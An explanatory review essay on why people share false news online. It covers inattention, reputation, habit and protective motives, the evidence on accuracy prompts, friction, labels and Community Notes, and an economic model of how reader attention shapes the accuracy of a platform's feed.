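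This is close to the inattention account, since people behave differently when a concern they already have comes to mind. But Pennycook and colleagues describe that concern as a dislike of sharing inaccurate content, whereas Guriev and colleagues describe it as a fear of looking ignorant to an audience. The two accounts would predict different behaviour from anonymous posters, who have no reputation to protect but may still dislike spreading falsehoods.

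The model's finer numbers may be unreliable. In one simulation, when the proportion of people who know for certain which stories are true rises from 4% to 6%, sharing of true tweets rises by 13.1 points and sharing of false ones falls by 6.6, mostly because people expect a more knowledgeable audience. It seems unlikely that two more well-informed people in every hundred would change everyone else's sharing this much.

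### Likes and followers

Social rewards might matter more than either politics or truth. Pennycook and Rand treat them mainly as a distraction and cite evidence that visible counts of likes and shares affect what people intend to share. But people might also want likes enough to pass on a story they suspect is false. The model of limited attention can include this motive as a fourth feature, the likes a story is expected to get, with its own weight. Suppose the first reader in the table thinks about accuracy and likes, and expects the story to get many likes. If those likes are worth 1.2 to them, the total is −0.9 + 1.2 = 0.3, and they share the story although they think it is false.

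Study 6 is a poor test of this idea because hypothetical shares earn no likes. Some participants who would sacrifice accuracy for likes on Facebook may therefore have been among the 51 who gave up sharing in the survey. The Twitter experiment involved real accounts, but its estimates do not isolate the desire for attention either, because the constant for each tweet combines the tweet's ability to attract attention with everything else that makes it popular.

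The surveys may also miss the most committed spreaders. Some people share falsehoods to provoke others or to cause chaos, and they would learn nothing from a reminder about accuracy. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they don't know whether their samples include the few people who share a very large amount of misinformation. If a small group produces much of the false news on a platform, a survey could describe most people correctly but misidentify the reasons behind most shares.

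### Habit

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood argued in a 2023 paper that many people share news out of habit. In their Study 2, 839 Mechanical Turk participants saw 16 headlines, half of them false. Half the participants chose what to share before rating accuracy, and the others rated accuracy first. The researchers measured habit by asking participants how far they agreed with statements such as that they shared news on Facebook automatically. The 15% with the strongest habits accounted for 39% of the false headlines that participants chose to share. Ceylan and colleagues concluded that considering accuracy reduced the spread of misinformation but did not deter the most habitual sharers.

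Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 audit by a project that rechecks published psychology studies, disputes that conclusion. Rating headlines for accuracy before deciding whether to share them raised the odds of sharing true headlines relative to false ones by about half. This gain barely varied with habit, and the variation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People with strong habits started out less discerning and remained so, but rating accuracy seems to have helped them about as much as anyone else. The remaining gap between habitual and other sharers is not evidence that habitual sharers failed to improve, because the gap would stay the same if everyone improved equally.

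The auditors found other faults. One of the four questions about habit mistakenly asked about reading news instead of sharing it. The main statistical model failed to converge, meaning that the software did not reach a stable solution, and the sample was probably too small to detect a difference between habitual and other sharers. The paper also reports results for "weak" habitual sharers, a group that could not exist because its members would have needed a score below the bottom of the scale. The auditors therefore decided not to repeat the experiment, though they say its findings could still be true. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood dispute how serious many of the faults are, and say the data show that both habitual and other sharers shared slightly less after rating accuracy.

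Habit and inattention are compatible explanations. In the limited-attention model, a habitual sharer could be someone who rarely thinks about accuracy. The practical disagreement is about whether a reminder can change that. The experiment provides fairly good evidence that habitual sharers are careless about truth, but little evidence that reminders work less well on them than on others.

### A duty to warn

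A study in Pakistan suggests that people may share a story they doubt because they want to protect others, whereas most of this research assumes that they do not care enough about truth. In *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan*, Sohail, Hassan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 adults with low incomes and limited schooling, for about 20 minutes each in Urdu. Many saw sharing as a responsibility to protect friends and relatives from scams, physical danger or illness. One explained, "We send it to each other so that no one falls into trouble". Another described passing on religious teaching as a continuing act of charity.

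People with this motive can think carefully about accuracy and still share something that is probably false. Suppose a true warning would do a friend 10 units of good and a false alarm would do 1 unit of harm. Sharing is worthwhile if

chance the warning is true × 10 > chance it is false × 1,

which holds whenever the chance of truth is above about 9%. Someone who gives a warning about a scam a 20% chance of being true would share it, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. In Study 6 this person would rate the headline inaccurate, share it anyway and count among the 16 with a preference for something other than accuracy. Yet the person is weighing the truth of the warning against the cost of staying silent, and a reminder to think about accuracy would change nothing.

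A quicker way to check stories might help. One participant estimated that looking for a story on several news organisations' YouTube channels would take 15 to 20 minutes, so although people considered established broadcasters the best authority, they rarely used them to verify anything. Instead they trusted their first impression, asked educated relatives or religious leaders, or accepted what a close friend had sent. In the terms of Study 6, accepting a friend's story is confusion, although it comes more from trusting a person than from misreading a headline.

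Thirty interviews cannot show how often people share for this reason, and people may remember their motives as kinder than they were. Some participants said they followed the opposite rule and kept quiet when in doubt, so that a rumour would not spread. They were particularly careful with religious claims, because they feared committing a sin by passing on something false. Some who found out they had shared a falsehood said they regretted it and had tried to correct it.

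## Do reminders, friction and labels improve what people share?

Platforms can try to reduce the sharing of false news without judging whether individual stories are true, by reminding people to think about accuracy or by adding a small step before they can share. They can also do some of the checking for readers and label stories with the results.

An accuracy prompt also tests whether inattention causes false sharing. It gives no information about the stories people are about to see, so in the limited-attention model described earlier, it should not affect people who share falsehoods knowingly or who believe them. If a prompt reduces false sharing, inattention probably caused some of that sharing. A failed prompt doesn't rule out inattention, because people may have ignored the prompt.

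### One question before the headlines

In Studies 3 and 4, Pennycook and colleagues asked about 1,500 Americans from Mechanical Turk how likely they would be to share 24 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants first rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline. This lowered their willingness to share false headlines, measured from 0 to 100, by 5.5 points in Study 3 and 5.8 in Study 4, but barely changed their willingness to share true ones.

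Participants may have guessed that the researchers cared about accuracy and answered to please them. Study 5, with 1,268 people matched to the American population, addresses part of this problem. Some participants rated how funny a headline was instead of how accurate, and their sharing did not change, so merely answering a question does not explain the effect. But a question about humour gives no hint that sharing falsehoods is bad, so participants asked about accuracy may still have been trying to please the researchers. Experiments on people who don't know they are being studied guard against this better.

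The pattern across headlines fits the inattention account well. The prompt reduced sharing most for headlines that other people had rated least believable, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. It also worked better on headlines that suited the participant's politics. If partisans were knowingly spreading falsehoods to help their side, they should have been least willing to give up those headlines.

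### Repeating the experiment

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. The average includes 11 unpublished experiments, so it does not depend on which results journals accepted, but it still reflects one group's methods and choice of headlines.

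Prompts cut willingness to share false headlines by 10% and had no clear effect on true ones. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average fell from 0.341 to 0.309 for false headlines and went from 0.396 to 0.404 for true ones. Sharing discernment, the gap between the two averages, therefore rose from 0.055 to 0.095. Pennycook and Rand describe this as a 72% increase, a large figure mainly because discernment was so low to begin with. If people shared at those rates from an equal mix of true and false stories, falsehoods would make up 46% of what they shared without a prompt and 43% with one.

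Combining several prompts worked about twice as well as asking a single question. In the eight experiments that included attention checks, prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the checks. This is what one would expect if people have to notice a prompt for it to work.

*How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021), an independent replication of a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and others on COVID-19 headlines, found a weaker effect. In the original, people who first rated the accuracy of one headline had 2.8 times the discernment of the control group. The replication found no effect among its first 701 participants. The team then added 882 more, as planned if that happened, and discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it. The evidence was still thin, since by one of the team's calculations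 the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt worked as if it did nothing.

The two teams' results are closer than these ratios suggest. On the 0-to-1 scale, willingness to share false headlines in the replication fell from about 0.41 to 0.38, or 7%. Pennycook and Rand found an 8% fall for the same kind of single question. The results differed on true headlines. Willingness to share these also fell slightly in the replication, though the change could be due to chance, so discernment rose by 1.5 points out of 100, compared with 3.4 in the pooled experiments.

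Roozenbeek and colleagues also asked whether the effect fades, since psychologists have found that some subtle cues lose their influence within seconds. In an exploratory analysis, they found borderline evidence that the prompt worked mainly on the first few headlines each person saw. Pennycook and Rand found a similar pattern in eight of their experiments, where the gain in discernment was 6.5 points over the first four headlines and 4.5 points over the rest. The effect seems to weaken early and then hold for a session of 20 or 30 headlines. Neither team tested whether it lasts until the next day.

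*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the replication record as "somewhat mixed" and mentions that prompts had no effect on a sample of American conservatives and Spanish far-right voters.

### Do prompts work on Republicans?

Several researchers have argued that prompts fail with Republicans, who on average share more false news than Democrats in these experiments. If that were true, inattention would not explain the behavior of many of the people who share the most false news. Roozenbeek and colleagues found a statistically significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. A small effect can easily reach significance in one group and miss it in another by chance.

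Researchers on opposing sides of this dispute then worked together on *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. They pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and agreed in advance on 70 ways to analyse the data, which varied in how they defined a Republican or conservative, whom they excluded and which prompts they counted. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans in all 70 analyses, but in half of them the effect was significantly smaller for Republicans than for Democrats. The difference was clearest when the prompt was a question about a single headline.

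So prompts work on Republicans, and the remaining disagreement is about whether they work less well. A smaller effect would not necessarily mean that Republicans care less about truth. Pennycook and Rand point out that a prompt can help only people who can recognise that a story is false, so a group that finds a particular set of false headlines more believable will respond less to the prompt.

### Other places and other mixtures of news

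Most of this evidence comes from Americans who chose among headlines, half of which were false. False stories are much rarer in an ordinary feed, so a reminder might have little effect there. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* reports that such prompts still work when false stories are rare. However, the prompt it tested was a strong one. Participants read that spreading misinformation is widely considered wrong and that over 80% of Americans think it very important to share only accurate content, and were then asked to rate a false headline. Social pressure, as well as attention, may have contributed to the effect.

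Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023) recruited about 15,000 people through Facebook advertisements for *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger showed them true and false posts about preventing and curing COVID-19 and asked which they wanted to share. The researchers first tried 40 combinations of interventions on 4,761 people, then tested the most promising ones on 10,531 others. Using new people for the second stage matters because the combination that does best out of 40 probably owes some of its result to chance.

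The accuracy prompt lowered intended sharing of false posts by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9% in relative terms, in a setting where people intended to share nearly half of the false posts they saw. The reduction was half as large as in the pooled American experiments.

### Prompts on real platforms

To test actual behaviour, Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rated as highly untrustworthy. Each message asked users how accurate they thought one non-political headline was. The researchers randomly assigned the date of each user's message, then compared the links users shared over the next 24 hours with those shared by users who had not yet been messaged.

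The researchers scored each link from 0 to 1 by how much fact-checkers trusted the site. Before the message, these users' links averaged 0.34, compared with 0.02 for Infowars and 0.93 for the New York Times. The message raised the average by 0.007, an improvement of about 2%, or about 5% excluding days on which a user would have posted nothing anyway. The gain came from posts that users shared without comment. When users added a comment, and so had presumably thought more about the post, the message made no detectable difference.

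A platform is unlikely to send private messages to everyone, but it can show advertisements. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and nine co-authors, 2024) reports trials on Facebook and Twitter. Five of the nine co-authors were affiliated with Meta, which owns Facebook.

The Facebook trial covered 33 million American users in early 2023. Over three weeks, half of them saw an average of 3.2 advertisements about accuracy in place of ordinary ones. These were images with tips for thinking critically, a nine-second video or a poll. Meta's team counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own software had flagged it. In the hour after the first advertisement, 1.8% fewer people shared any misinformation than in the control group. Among the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the week before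 the trial, the reduction was 2.6%. The other users' behaviour did not measurably change, since hardly any of them would have shared misinformation in that hour anyway.

The advertisements did not significantly reduce the sharing of other posts, which matters to a company that earns money from user activity. But the researchers also detected no effect on misinformation over the full three weeks.

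On Twitter, the academic members of the team showed advertisements to users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites, tweets about the "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian protest against vaccine rules. These three experiments included 75,763 users, counting the control groups. Users assigned to the campaign shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control groups. Only about 60% of them saw any advertisements, so the estimated reduction among those who saw at least one was larger, at 6.3%. The campaign showed about three advertisements a day, drawn from 50 videos, and its effect did not fade over periods of one to three weeks. In a fourth experiment, on users who had not recently shared low-quality links, the advertisements had no detectable effect, and with all four experiments combined the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

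### How 2.6% and 51% can both be true

Inattention accounted for an estimated 51% of false-headline sharing in Study 6, discussed earlier. The Facebook advertisements reduced the number of people sharing misinformation by 2.6%. Results between these two show that the reduction depends heavily on how strongly researchers directed people's attention.

| What people experienced | Setting | Fall in false sharing |
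|---|---|---|
| Rated every headline's accuracy before deciding | Pennycook and colleagues, Study 6 | 51% |
| One or more prompts before the headlines | Pennycook and Rand, 20 surveys | 10% |
| One prompt before the posts | Offer-Westort and colleagues, survey on Messenger | 4.9% |
| About three advertisements a day, among users who saw any | Lin and Pennycook, Twitter | 6.3% |
| One advertisement, over the next hour | Lin and Pennycook, recent sharers on Facebook | 2.6% |
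| About three advertisements in three weeks | Lin and Pennycook, Facebook | none detected |

A simple formula connects these numbers. Let I be the proportion of false sharing that is due to inattention, n the proportion of users who notice the prompt, and k the proportion of their otherwise inattentive decisions in which the prompt makes them think about accuracy. Then

fall in false sharing = I × n × k

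In Study 6, participants had to consider accuracy every time, so n and k were both close to 1 and the fall was close to I. In the surveys with a prompt at the start, nearly everyone saw the prompt, but the fall was only 10%. If I was also 0.51 in those surveys, k was about 0.2, meaning that the prompt worked in one inattentive decision out of five. Many people scroll past advertisements on Facebook, so if only a quarter of users took in the one with the prompt, the expected fall would be 0.51 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2.6%.

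That match does not confirm the 51%, because other values fit equally well. If inattention caused only 20% of the misinformation sharing on Facebook and 65% of users noticed the advertisement, the fall would again be 2.6%. Inattention probably causes a smaller share of misinformation sharing on Facebook than in Study 6, whose headlines may have been unusually easy to recognise as false. The field trials therefore show that inattention causes some real-world sharing of falsehoods, but not how much.

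Fading attention can explain why the effect disappeared over three weeks. If a user spends an hour a day on Facebook, 21 hours in all, and each of the 3.2 advertisements lowers misinformation sharing by 2.6% for one hour, the average reduction is 2.6% × 3.2 / 21, or 0.4%. An effect that small would be hard to detect even with 33 million users, because only a small minority share any misinformation.

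The two experiments also counted different things, but this explains little of the gap. Study 6 counted headlines, whereas the 2.6% figure is based on the number of people who shared any false posts, so someone who shared two instead of three would not affect it. When Lin and Pennycook's team counted posts instead, the fall was about 3%.

Other features of the field trials also reduce the measured effect. Software and trust scores misclassify some posts, which makes the difference between the treatment and control groups look smaller. People in the control group also see less misinformation when their friends in the treatment group stop sharing it, which makes the groups more alike. A platform that prompted everyone might therefore gain more than the trials suggest, because followers can't pass on a post that was never shared with them.

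### Making people take an extra step

Friction means making it slightly harder to share. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested steps small enough for a platform to add to its share button. Some of the 1,668 participants had to tick a box saying whether a headline was accurate, and others also had to give their reasons. Both steps reduced the sharing of true and false headlines, but reduced the sharing of false ones more. Writing a reason further lowered the proportion of false headlines among those shared, but also choosing reasons from a checklist brought no additional improvement.

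Whether such a result is good depends on how one measures it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a person who shares 20% of true stories and 10% of false ones, and after an intervention shares 15% and 5%. Discernment is 10 points both before and after. But if the person sees equal numbers of true and false stories, the false ones fall from a third of what they share to a quarter. The improvement compounds when stories pass through several people. If everyone in a chain behaves like this person and sees only what the previous one shared, then after three people there is one false story for every 8 true ones without the intervention, and one for every 27 with it. However, each person also shares a quarter fewer of the true stories they see.

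An accuracy prompt should leave the sharing of true stories alone, but friction discourages people from sharing true and false stories alike. It mostly prevents the shares people care about least. A partisan may still share a false story they love if it takes an extra click, while someone with an accurate report on a council budget may not bother. Friction improves the mix only if people are less keen to share false stories than true ones, or if the pause makes them think about accuracy. In the Twitter experiment by Guriev and colleagues, described earlier, the effort of rating tweets deterred about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have shared something.

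Twitter tried friction on all its users in October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election. When somebody pressed the retweet button, Twitter opened a window inviting them to add a comment, so passing on a post unchanged took an extra step. The economists Daniel Ershov and Juan Morales studied tweets from American news outlets and found that people shared significantly less news after the change. Left-wing outlets lost more shares than right-wing ones, and conservative users responded less to the change than others. Visits to the outlets' websites also fell. Friction applied equally to every post can thus affect publishers unequally, and those that depend on social media can lose visitors even if their stories are true.

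The same year, Twitter began asking people who were about to retweet an article they had not opened whether they would like to read it first. Twitter reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing this question. But people can open an article without checking whether it is true, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they shared fewer false stories.

### Labels

A label saves the reader most of the work of checking. Some labels rate the source, for example with a trust score beside a publisher's name, and others rate a particular story.

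Source labels have had limited average effects on what people read, according to research by Aslett, Guess and others that Capozza and colleagues cite. Information about sources seems more useful when people are choosing whom to follow. Capozza and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman found that people followed less reliable pages than they said they wanted, and that telling them how reliable the sources were improved their choices. This makes sense if attention is scarce, because readers have to notice a label on each story, while unfollowing an unreliable page once reduces how many of its stories they see from then on.

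Labels on individual stories have a mixed record. Survey experiments have often found that people are less willing to share a story that carries a warning. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say that Facebook replaced its red warning flags with links to related articles under the posts because the flags encouraged people to click. In the trial in Kenya and Nigeria, neither fact-check labels nor related articles reduced people's intention to share false posts, and the estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable effect unlikely.

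Fact-checkers can also check only a small part of what people post, and readers may take a missing label as a sign that a story is true. A later section covers when this partial checking can backfire.

### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, leaves the labelling to its users. Under its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the corrections. X displays a correction only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

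Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, studied 237,677 English-language posts for which volunteers had written notes between October 2022 and June 2024. They paired each post that received a visible note with a similar one whose notes X never displayed, and compared how reposts changed in the two groups. They needed the comparison because nearly every post spreads more slowly as it ages. If reposts fell from 100 an hour to 50 for posts without a visible note, and from 100 to 19 for posts with one, the note would have cut reposts by 31 of the expected 50, or 62%.

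A later version of the analysis puts the average reduction in the spread of misleading posts at 61.2%, according to JLU Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*. The reduction was 39% in the first hour after a note appeared and 68% by the twelfth, probably partly because each person who doesn't repost leaves fewer people to see the post. Notes had somewhat less effect on posts about politics, health and the economy than on posts about other subjects.

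A 61% reduction is far larger than the effect of any reminder on a real platform. The two effects are not directly comparable, because a note is attached to a single post that volunteers have already judged misleading, while a reminder has to work on everything a person sees. But a note also puts the objection directly under the post, so readers do not have to remember that accuracy matters and then find out whether the post is true. It can therefore influence people who would have been confused as well as those who were inattentive.

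Notes prevent fewer reposts than they could because they arrive late. Half of them appeared more than 18 hours after the post. A typical post had received half of its reposts within about six hours, when only 13.5% of the notes were visible. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes prevented 15.3% of all reposts in a post's first 36 hours, and would have prevented 53% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts (2024)* similarly reports that notes cut spread after they appeared by almost half, but total retweets by only 16–21%.

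These averages cover only posts that got a visible note, and most didn't. X displayed about one in ten of the notes that volunteers wrote, so only 36,073 of the 237,677 posts they tried to correct had a visible note. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a note prevented 446 reposts on average. If that held for all 36,073 posts, notes prevented about 16 million reposts, while the full set of posts received 431 million, a reduction of less than 4%. Some of the uncorrected posts were presumably accurate, so the loss from missing notes is smaller than this suggests. Still, the small reduction helps explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that launching the programme had reduced overall engagement with misleading tweets.

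Note coverage is worst when events move quickly. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, sampled widely read false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 and found that only 10% received a visible note. It also found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged subjects often went unpublished. The requirement that opponents agree keeps partisans from using notes against each other, but it also blocks corrections on the subjects where they disagree most.

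Notes may also influence the people who write posts. Chuai and colleagues found that authors deleted 17.3% of the posts with visible notes and 9.8% of those without. Because authors may be more likely to regret misleading posts anyway, Chuai and colleagues also compared posts whose notes had barely passed X's threshold for display with posts whose notes had barely missed it. The odds of deletion were about twice as high just above the threshold. A separate study described by the University of Rochester found that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post when its note was public than when only volunteers could see it. An author who expects a public correction has a reason to check before posting, which reminders to readers cannot provide.

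Since late 2025, X has let AI accounts write notes to speed up the process. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counts 27 such accounts. Human volunteers rate these notes in the same way as others, so faster writing doesn't shorten the time it takes people with different views to read a note and agree on it.

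## How much checking is worth a reader's effort?

Fact-checkers and volunteers can label only a small part of what people see, so readers have to decide how closely to look at the rest. In the earlier example, a reader faced a fixed chance of falsehood and either checked completely or not at all. Real readers can look more or less closely, and their chance of meeting a false story depends partly on how carefully other people looked before sharing. Danenberg and Fudenberg (last revised September 2026) include both features in their model. Attention in the model is endogenous, meaning that readers choose how closely to look by weighing the effort against the benefit, as in the theory of rational inattention.

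### Drawing a story

In the model, a platform holds a stock of true and false stories, of which a fraction y are true. In each period, a new reader draws one story at random and sees at once how interesting it is. Half of the true stories are very interesting and half are mildly interesting. A larger fraction δ of the false stories are very interesting. The model leaves out boring stories, which people hardly ever share.

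Next, the reader chooses a level of attention, a, between 0 and 1. This takes effort c × a², so a quick look takes little effort and close scrutiny takes a lot. The reader then gets a signal about the story, in which true stories always look true. A false story looks true with probability θ(1 − a), where θ is its credibility, the chance that it fools a reader who gives it no attention. If θ is 0.8, a fifth of false stories are crude enough for anyone to spot. A reader with a = 0.5 also catches half of the others, so 40% of all false stories get through.

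Finally, the reader decides whether to share the story. Sharing a true, mildly interesting story has a payoff of 1, and not sharing has a payoff of 0. The payoff from sharing rises by λ if the story is very interesting and falls by μ if it is false. Danenberg and Fudenberg assume that μ is greater than 1 + λ, so nobody shares a story they know to be false, however interesting it is.

Sharing the story adds ρ copies of it to the platform. Whether or not the reader shares it, one new true story and κ new false ones arrive, and the next reader draws from this slightly different stock.

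### Carelessness in a mostly true feed

Suppose that the story is mildly interesting, and let q be the chance that it is false. True stories of this kind make up y/2 of the stock and false ones make up (1 − y)(1 − δ), so

q = 2(1 − y)(1 − δ) / [y + 2(1 − y)(1 − δ)]

Attention helps only if the story is false and not obviously so, which has probability qθ. In that case, noticing the falsehood saves the reader a loss of μ − 1. A small increase in attention therefore brings a benefit of qθ(μ − 1) per unit, while its cost per unit is 2ca, the slope of ca². The reader adds attention until the two are equal:

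a = qθ(μ − 1) / 2c = (μ − 1)(1 − y)(1 − δ)θ / [c(y + 2(1 − y)(1 − δ))]

If μ = 3, λ = 0.5, θ = 0.8, c = 1 and δ = 0.6, the reader loses 2 by sharing a mildly interesting falsehood, as in the earlier example, and the formula reduces to a = 0.8q.

| True stories in the feed | Chance that a mildly interesting story is false | Attention | False stories of this kind that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 3% | 77% |
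| 80% | 17% | 13% | 69% |
| 60% | 35% | 28% | 58% |
| 50% | 44% | none | none, because readers don't share |

Readers become careless when their feed is mostly true. When 95% of stories are true, 77% of mildly interesting falsehoods get past readers, close to the 80% that would if they paid no attention at all. This carelessness does little damage as long as the feed stays mostly true, because few of its stories are false. Out of 100 stories, only two are false and mildly interesting, and one or two of those get past readers. When only 60% of stories are true, 16 out of 100 are false and mildly interesting, and about nine get past readers even though they take more care.

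In the feed that is 80% true, very interesting stories get about as much attention as mildly interesting ones (14% against 13%) because two effects nearly cancel out. Very interesting stories are more likely to be false (23% are), which gives the reader more reason to check them. But the bonus of 0.5 reduces the loss from sharing a falsehood to 1.5, which gives the reader less reason to check.

Readers stop sharing mildly interesting stories when fewer than about 51% of stories are true. When half are true, sharing these stories carefully still gains slightly more from the true ones than it loses on the false ones, but not enough to justify the effort of paying attention. Readers keep sharing very interesting stories until the true fraction falls to 44%. Below that they share nothing and stop paying attention, since in this model the only reason to find out whether a story is true is to decide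 whether to share it.

Other economists have found similar feedback between the amount of false news and how much people check. *Misinformation in Social Media* (Cisternas and Vásquez, 2022) presents a model in which widespread verification makes fake news rarer, which encourages people to share without verifying. *Optimal Inspection of Rumors in Networks* (Merlino and Tabasso, 2022) models a true message and a false rumour that spread at the same time. More rumours lead people to inspect more of what they hear, which can help the truth spread. A planner who wanted as many people as possible to hear the truth might therefore let some rumours circulate.

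### Two futures for the same platform

Sharing a story adds copies of it to the feed, so readers' choices change what later readers see. Suppose people post three invented stories for every two true ones (κ = 1.5) and each share adds ten copies (ρ = 10). If nobody shared anything, the feed would settle at 40% true, the same as the new posts. If readers share both kinds of story, they pass on every true story they draw and only some of the false ones, which raises the feed to about 70% true.

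Either outcome can last. When 70% of the stories in a feed are true, sharing is worthwhile, so readers keep filtering out falsehoods. When 40% are true, below the 44% threshold, nobody shares, so nothing raises the proportion of true stories.

An early shock can therefore decide a platform's future. Suppose a new platform has 100 stories, 60 of them true, and somebody posts 40 invented ones in a day. The true fraction falls to 43%, readers stop sharing, new posts that are only 40% true keep arriving, and the feed never recovers. If the same 40 stories arrived once the platform had 10,000 stories, the true fraction would fall only from 60% to 59.8%, and nobody would change their behaviour. Chance can have the same effect as a deliberate attack, since much depends on which stories the first few readers draw.

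Danenberg and Fudenberg suggest that the same logic could apply to a single topic. They point to two Reddit communities about COVID-19 that started with similar users and posts. Reddit made one the official community, with stricter moderation. It attracted science enthusiasts, while the other became a centre for conspiracy theories. This fits the model, but the stricter moderation alone could have separated the communities, regardless of how much attention readers paid.

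The same mechanism can magnify the effect of a small increase in the production of falsehoods. In the worked example, with three false stories posted for every true one, the feed can stay at about 53% true. With 3.3 false stories for every true one, readers no longer gain from sharing and the feed falls to 23% true, although the true fraction of new posts has fallen only from 25% to 23%. Almost all of the drop in the feed occurs because readers stop sharing true stories. Danenberg and Fudenberg conclude that acting against the producers of false news may work better than stopping stories already on the platform.

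### When wider reach helps

Social media lets one person send the truth to thousands of others, as well as the falsehoods people often blame it for spreading. In the model, greater reach (a higher ρ) improves the feed if readers are discerning, meaning they are more likely to share a true story they draw than a false one.

Readers who share both mildly and very interesting stories are always discerning, because they share every true story and reject at least the crude falsehoods. Readers who share only mildly interesting stories are always discerning too. As reach grows without limit, both groups' feeds approach 100% true. Readers who share only very interesting stories may not be discerning, because they share half of the true stories they draw and a fraction δθ(1 − a) of the false ones. If false stories are striking and credible enough, that fraction exceeds a half, and every extra copy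 makes the feed worse.

A small change in the fraction of false stories that are very interesting can decide whether wider reach makes a feed more or less accurate. Danenberg and Fudenberg give an example in which a quarter of new posts are true and readers hardly mind spreading a very interesting falsehood. Sharing one lowers their payoff by 0.1, while sharing a very interesting truth raises it by 1.45. If 57% of false stories are very interesting, and readers share only very interesting stories, wider reach raises the fraction of the feed that is true. If 57.6% are, wider reach lowers it, though never below about 24%, because readers look more closely as the feed gets worse. If 80% are, the fraction falls as reach grows until it is only about 9%, when readers are on the verge of sharing nothing.

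No platform could estimate δ precisely enough to tell 57% from 57.6%. But a platform could measure discernment by comparing how often its users share the true and false stories they see. In the survey experiments on accuracy prompts, people who had seen no prompt were more willing to share true headlines than false ones. On that evidence, wider reach would help a little, but the difference was small and researchers had chosen the headlines.

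### Less believable falsehoods

In the model, a platform that makes false stories less credible does not always reduce their number. Fewer of them fool inattentive readers, but readers who expect falsehoods to be obvious pay less attention, so they miss more of the subtle ones.

For readers who lose only 0.5 by sharing a mildly interesting falsehood (μ = 1.5) and need little effort to be attentive (c = 0.25), the formula gives a = 0.7θ if 70% of mildly interesting stories are false. When almost every falsehood looks genuine (θ close to 1), attention is about 70%, and about 30% of falsehoods pass. When three in ten falsehoods are obviously made up (θ = 0.7), attention drops to 49%, and about 36% of falsehoods pass.

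Danenberg and Fudenberg infer that a propagandist who could make every made-up story perfectly credible at no cost might choose not to. They suggest this partly explains the "firehose of falsehood", two RAND researchers' name for Russian propaganda that shamelessly spreads partial truths and outright fictions. There are simpler explanations, such as that sloppy stories are cheap to write.

At a given mix of stories, greater credibility reduces the number of falsehoods that pass only when attention is above one half. Attention equals q, the chance that the story is false, multiplied by θ(μ − 1)/2c, which Danenberg and Fudenberg assume is below 1. Attention is therefore always lower than q, so it can exceed one half only if most stories of that kind are false. In the panel of Facebook users described earlier, only 2.5% of clicks went to sites with a reputation for fake or hyperpartisan news.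 The effect could occur in a channel devoted to conspiracy theories, but it is unlikely in an ordinary feed.

In Danenberg and Fudenberg's numerical example for readers who share both kinds of story, about 42% of the stories in the feed are true. That fraction falls as credibility rises to about 0.95, then recovers by less than a hundredth of a percentage point as credibility rises further.

Less credible falsehoods can also do more damage even when the feed isn't full of them. For some parameter values, the feed settles at the point where readers are indifferent about sharing very interesting stories. If falsehoods become easier to spot, sharing becomes worthwhile even in a somewhat worse feed, so more readers share these stories and the feed gets worse until they are indifferent again. Reducing the effort that attention takes also makes the feed worse in this case, although everywhere else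 in the model it either raises the fraction of true stories or leaves it unchanged.

### Flagging some stories and not others

The same mathematics applies to fact-checking if θ stands for the chance that a false story escapes a platform's flag. In the example where attention takes little effort, flagging three falsehoods in ten would raise the proportion that readers let through from 30% to 36%. Flagging a few falsehoods could be worse than flagging none, because readers check unflagged stories less carefully.

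Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, had already reached a similar conclusion by considering what readers believe instead of how closely they look. If a platform marks only false stories, an unmarked story may be unchecked, or checked and found to be true. Suppose that half of all stories are false and that fact-checkers examine three-quarters of them without error. Of every 100 stories, they flag 37.5, which leaves 12.5 false stories among 62.5 unflagged ones. The chance that an unflagged story is false drops from 50% to 20%. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that inferring that unflagged stories are more likely to be true is "actually perfectly rational".

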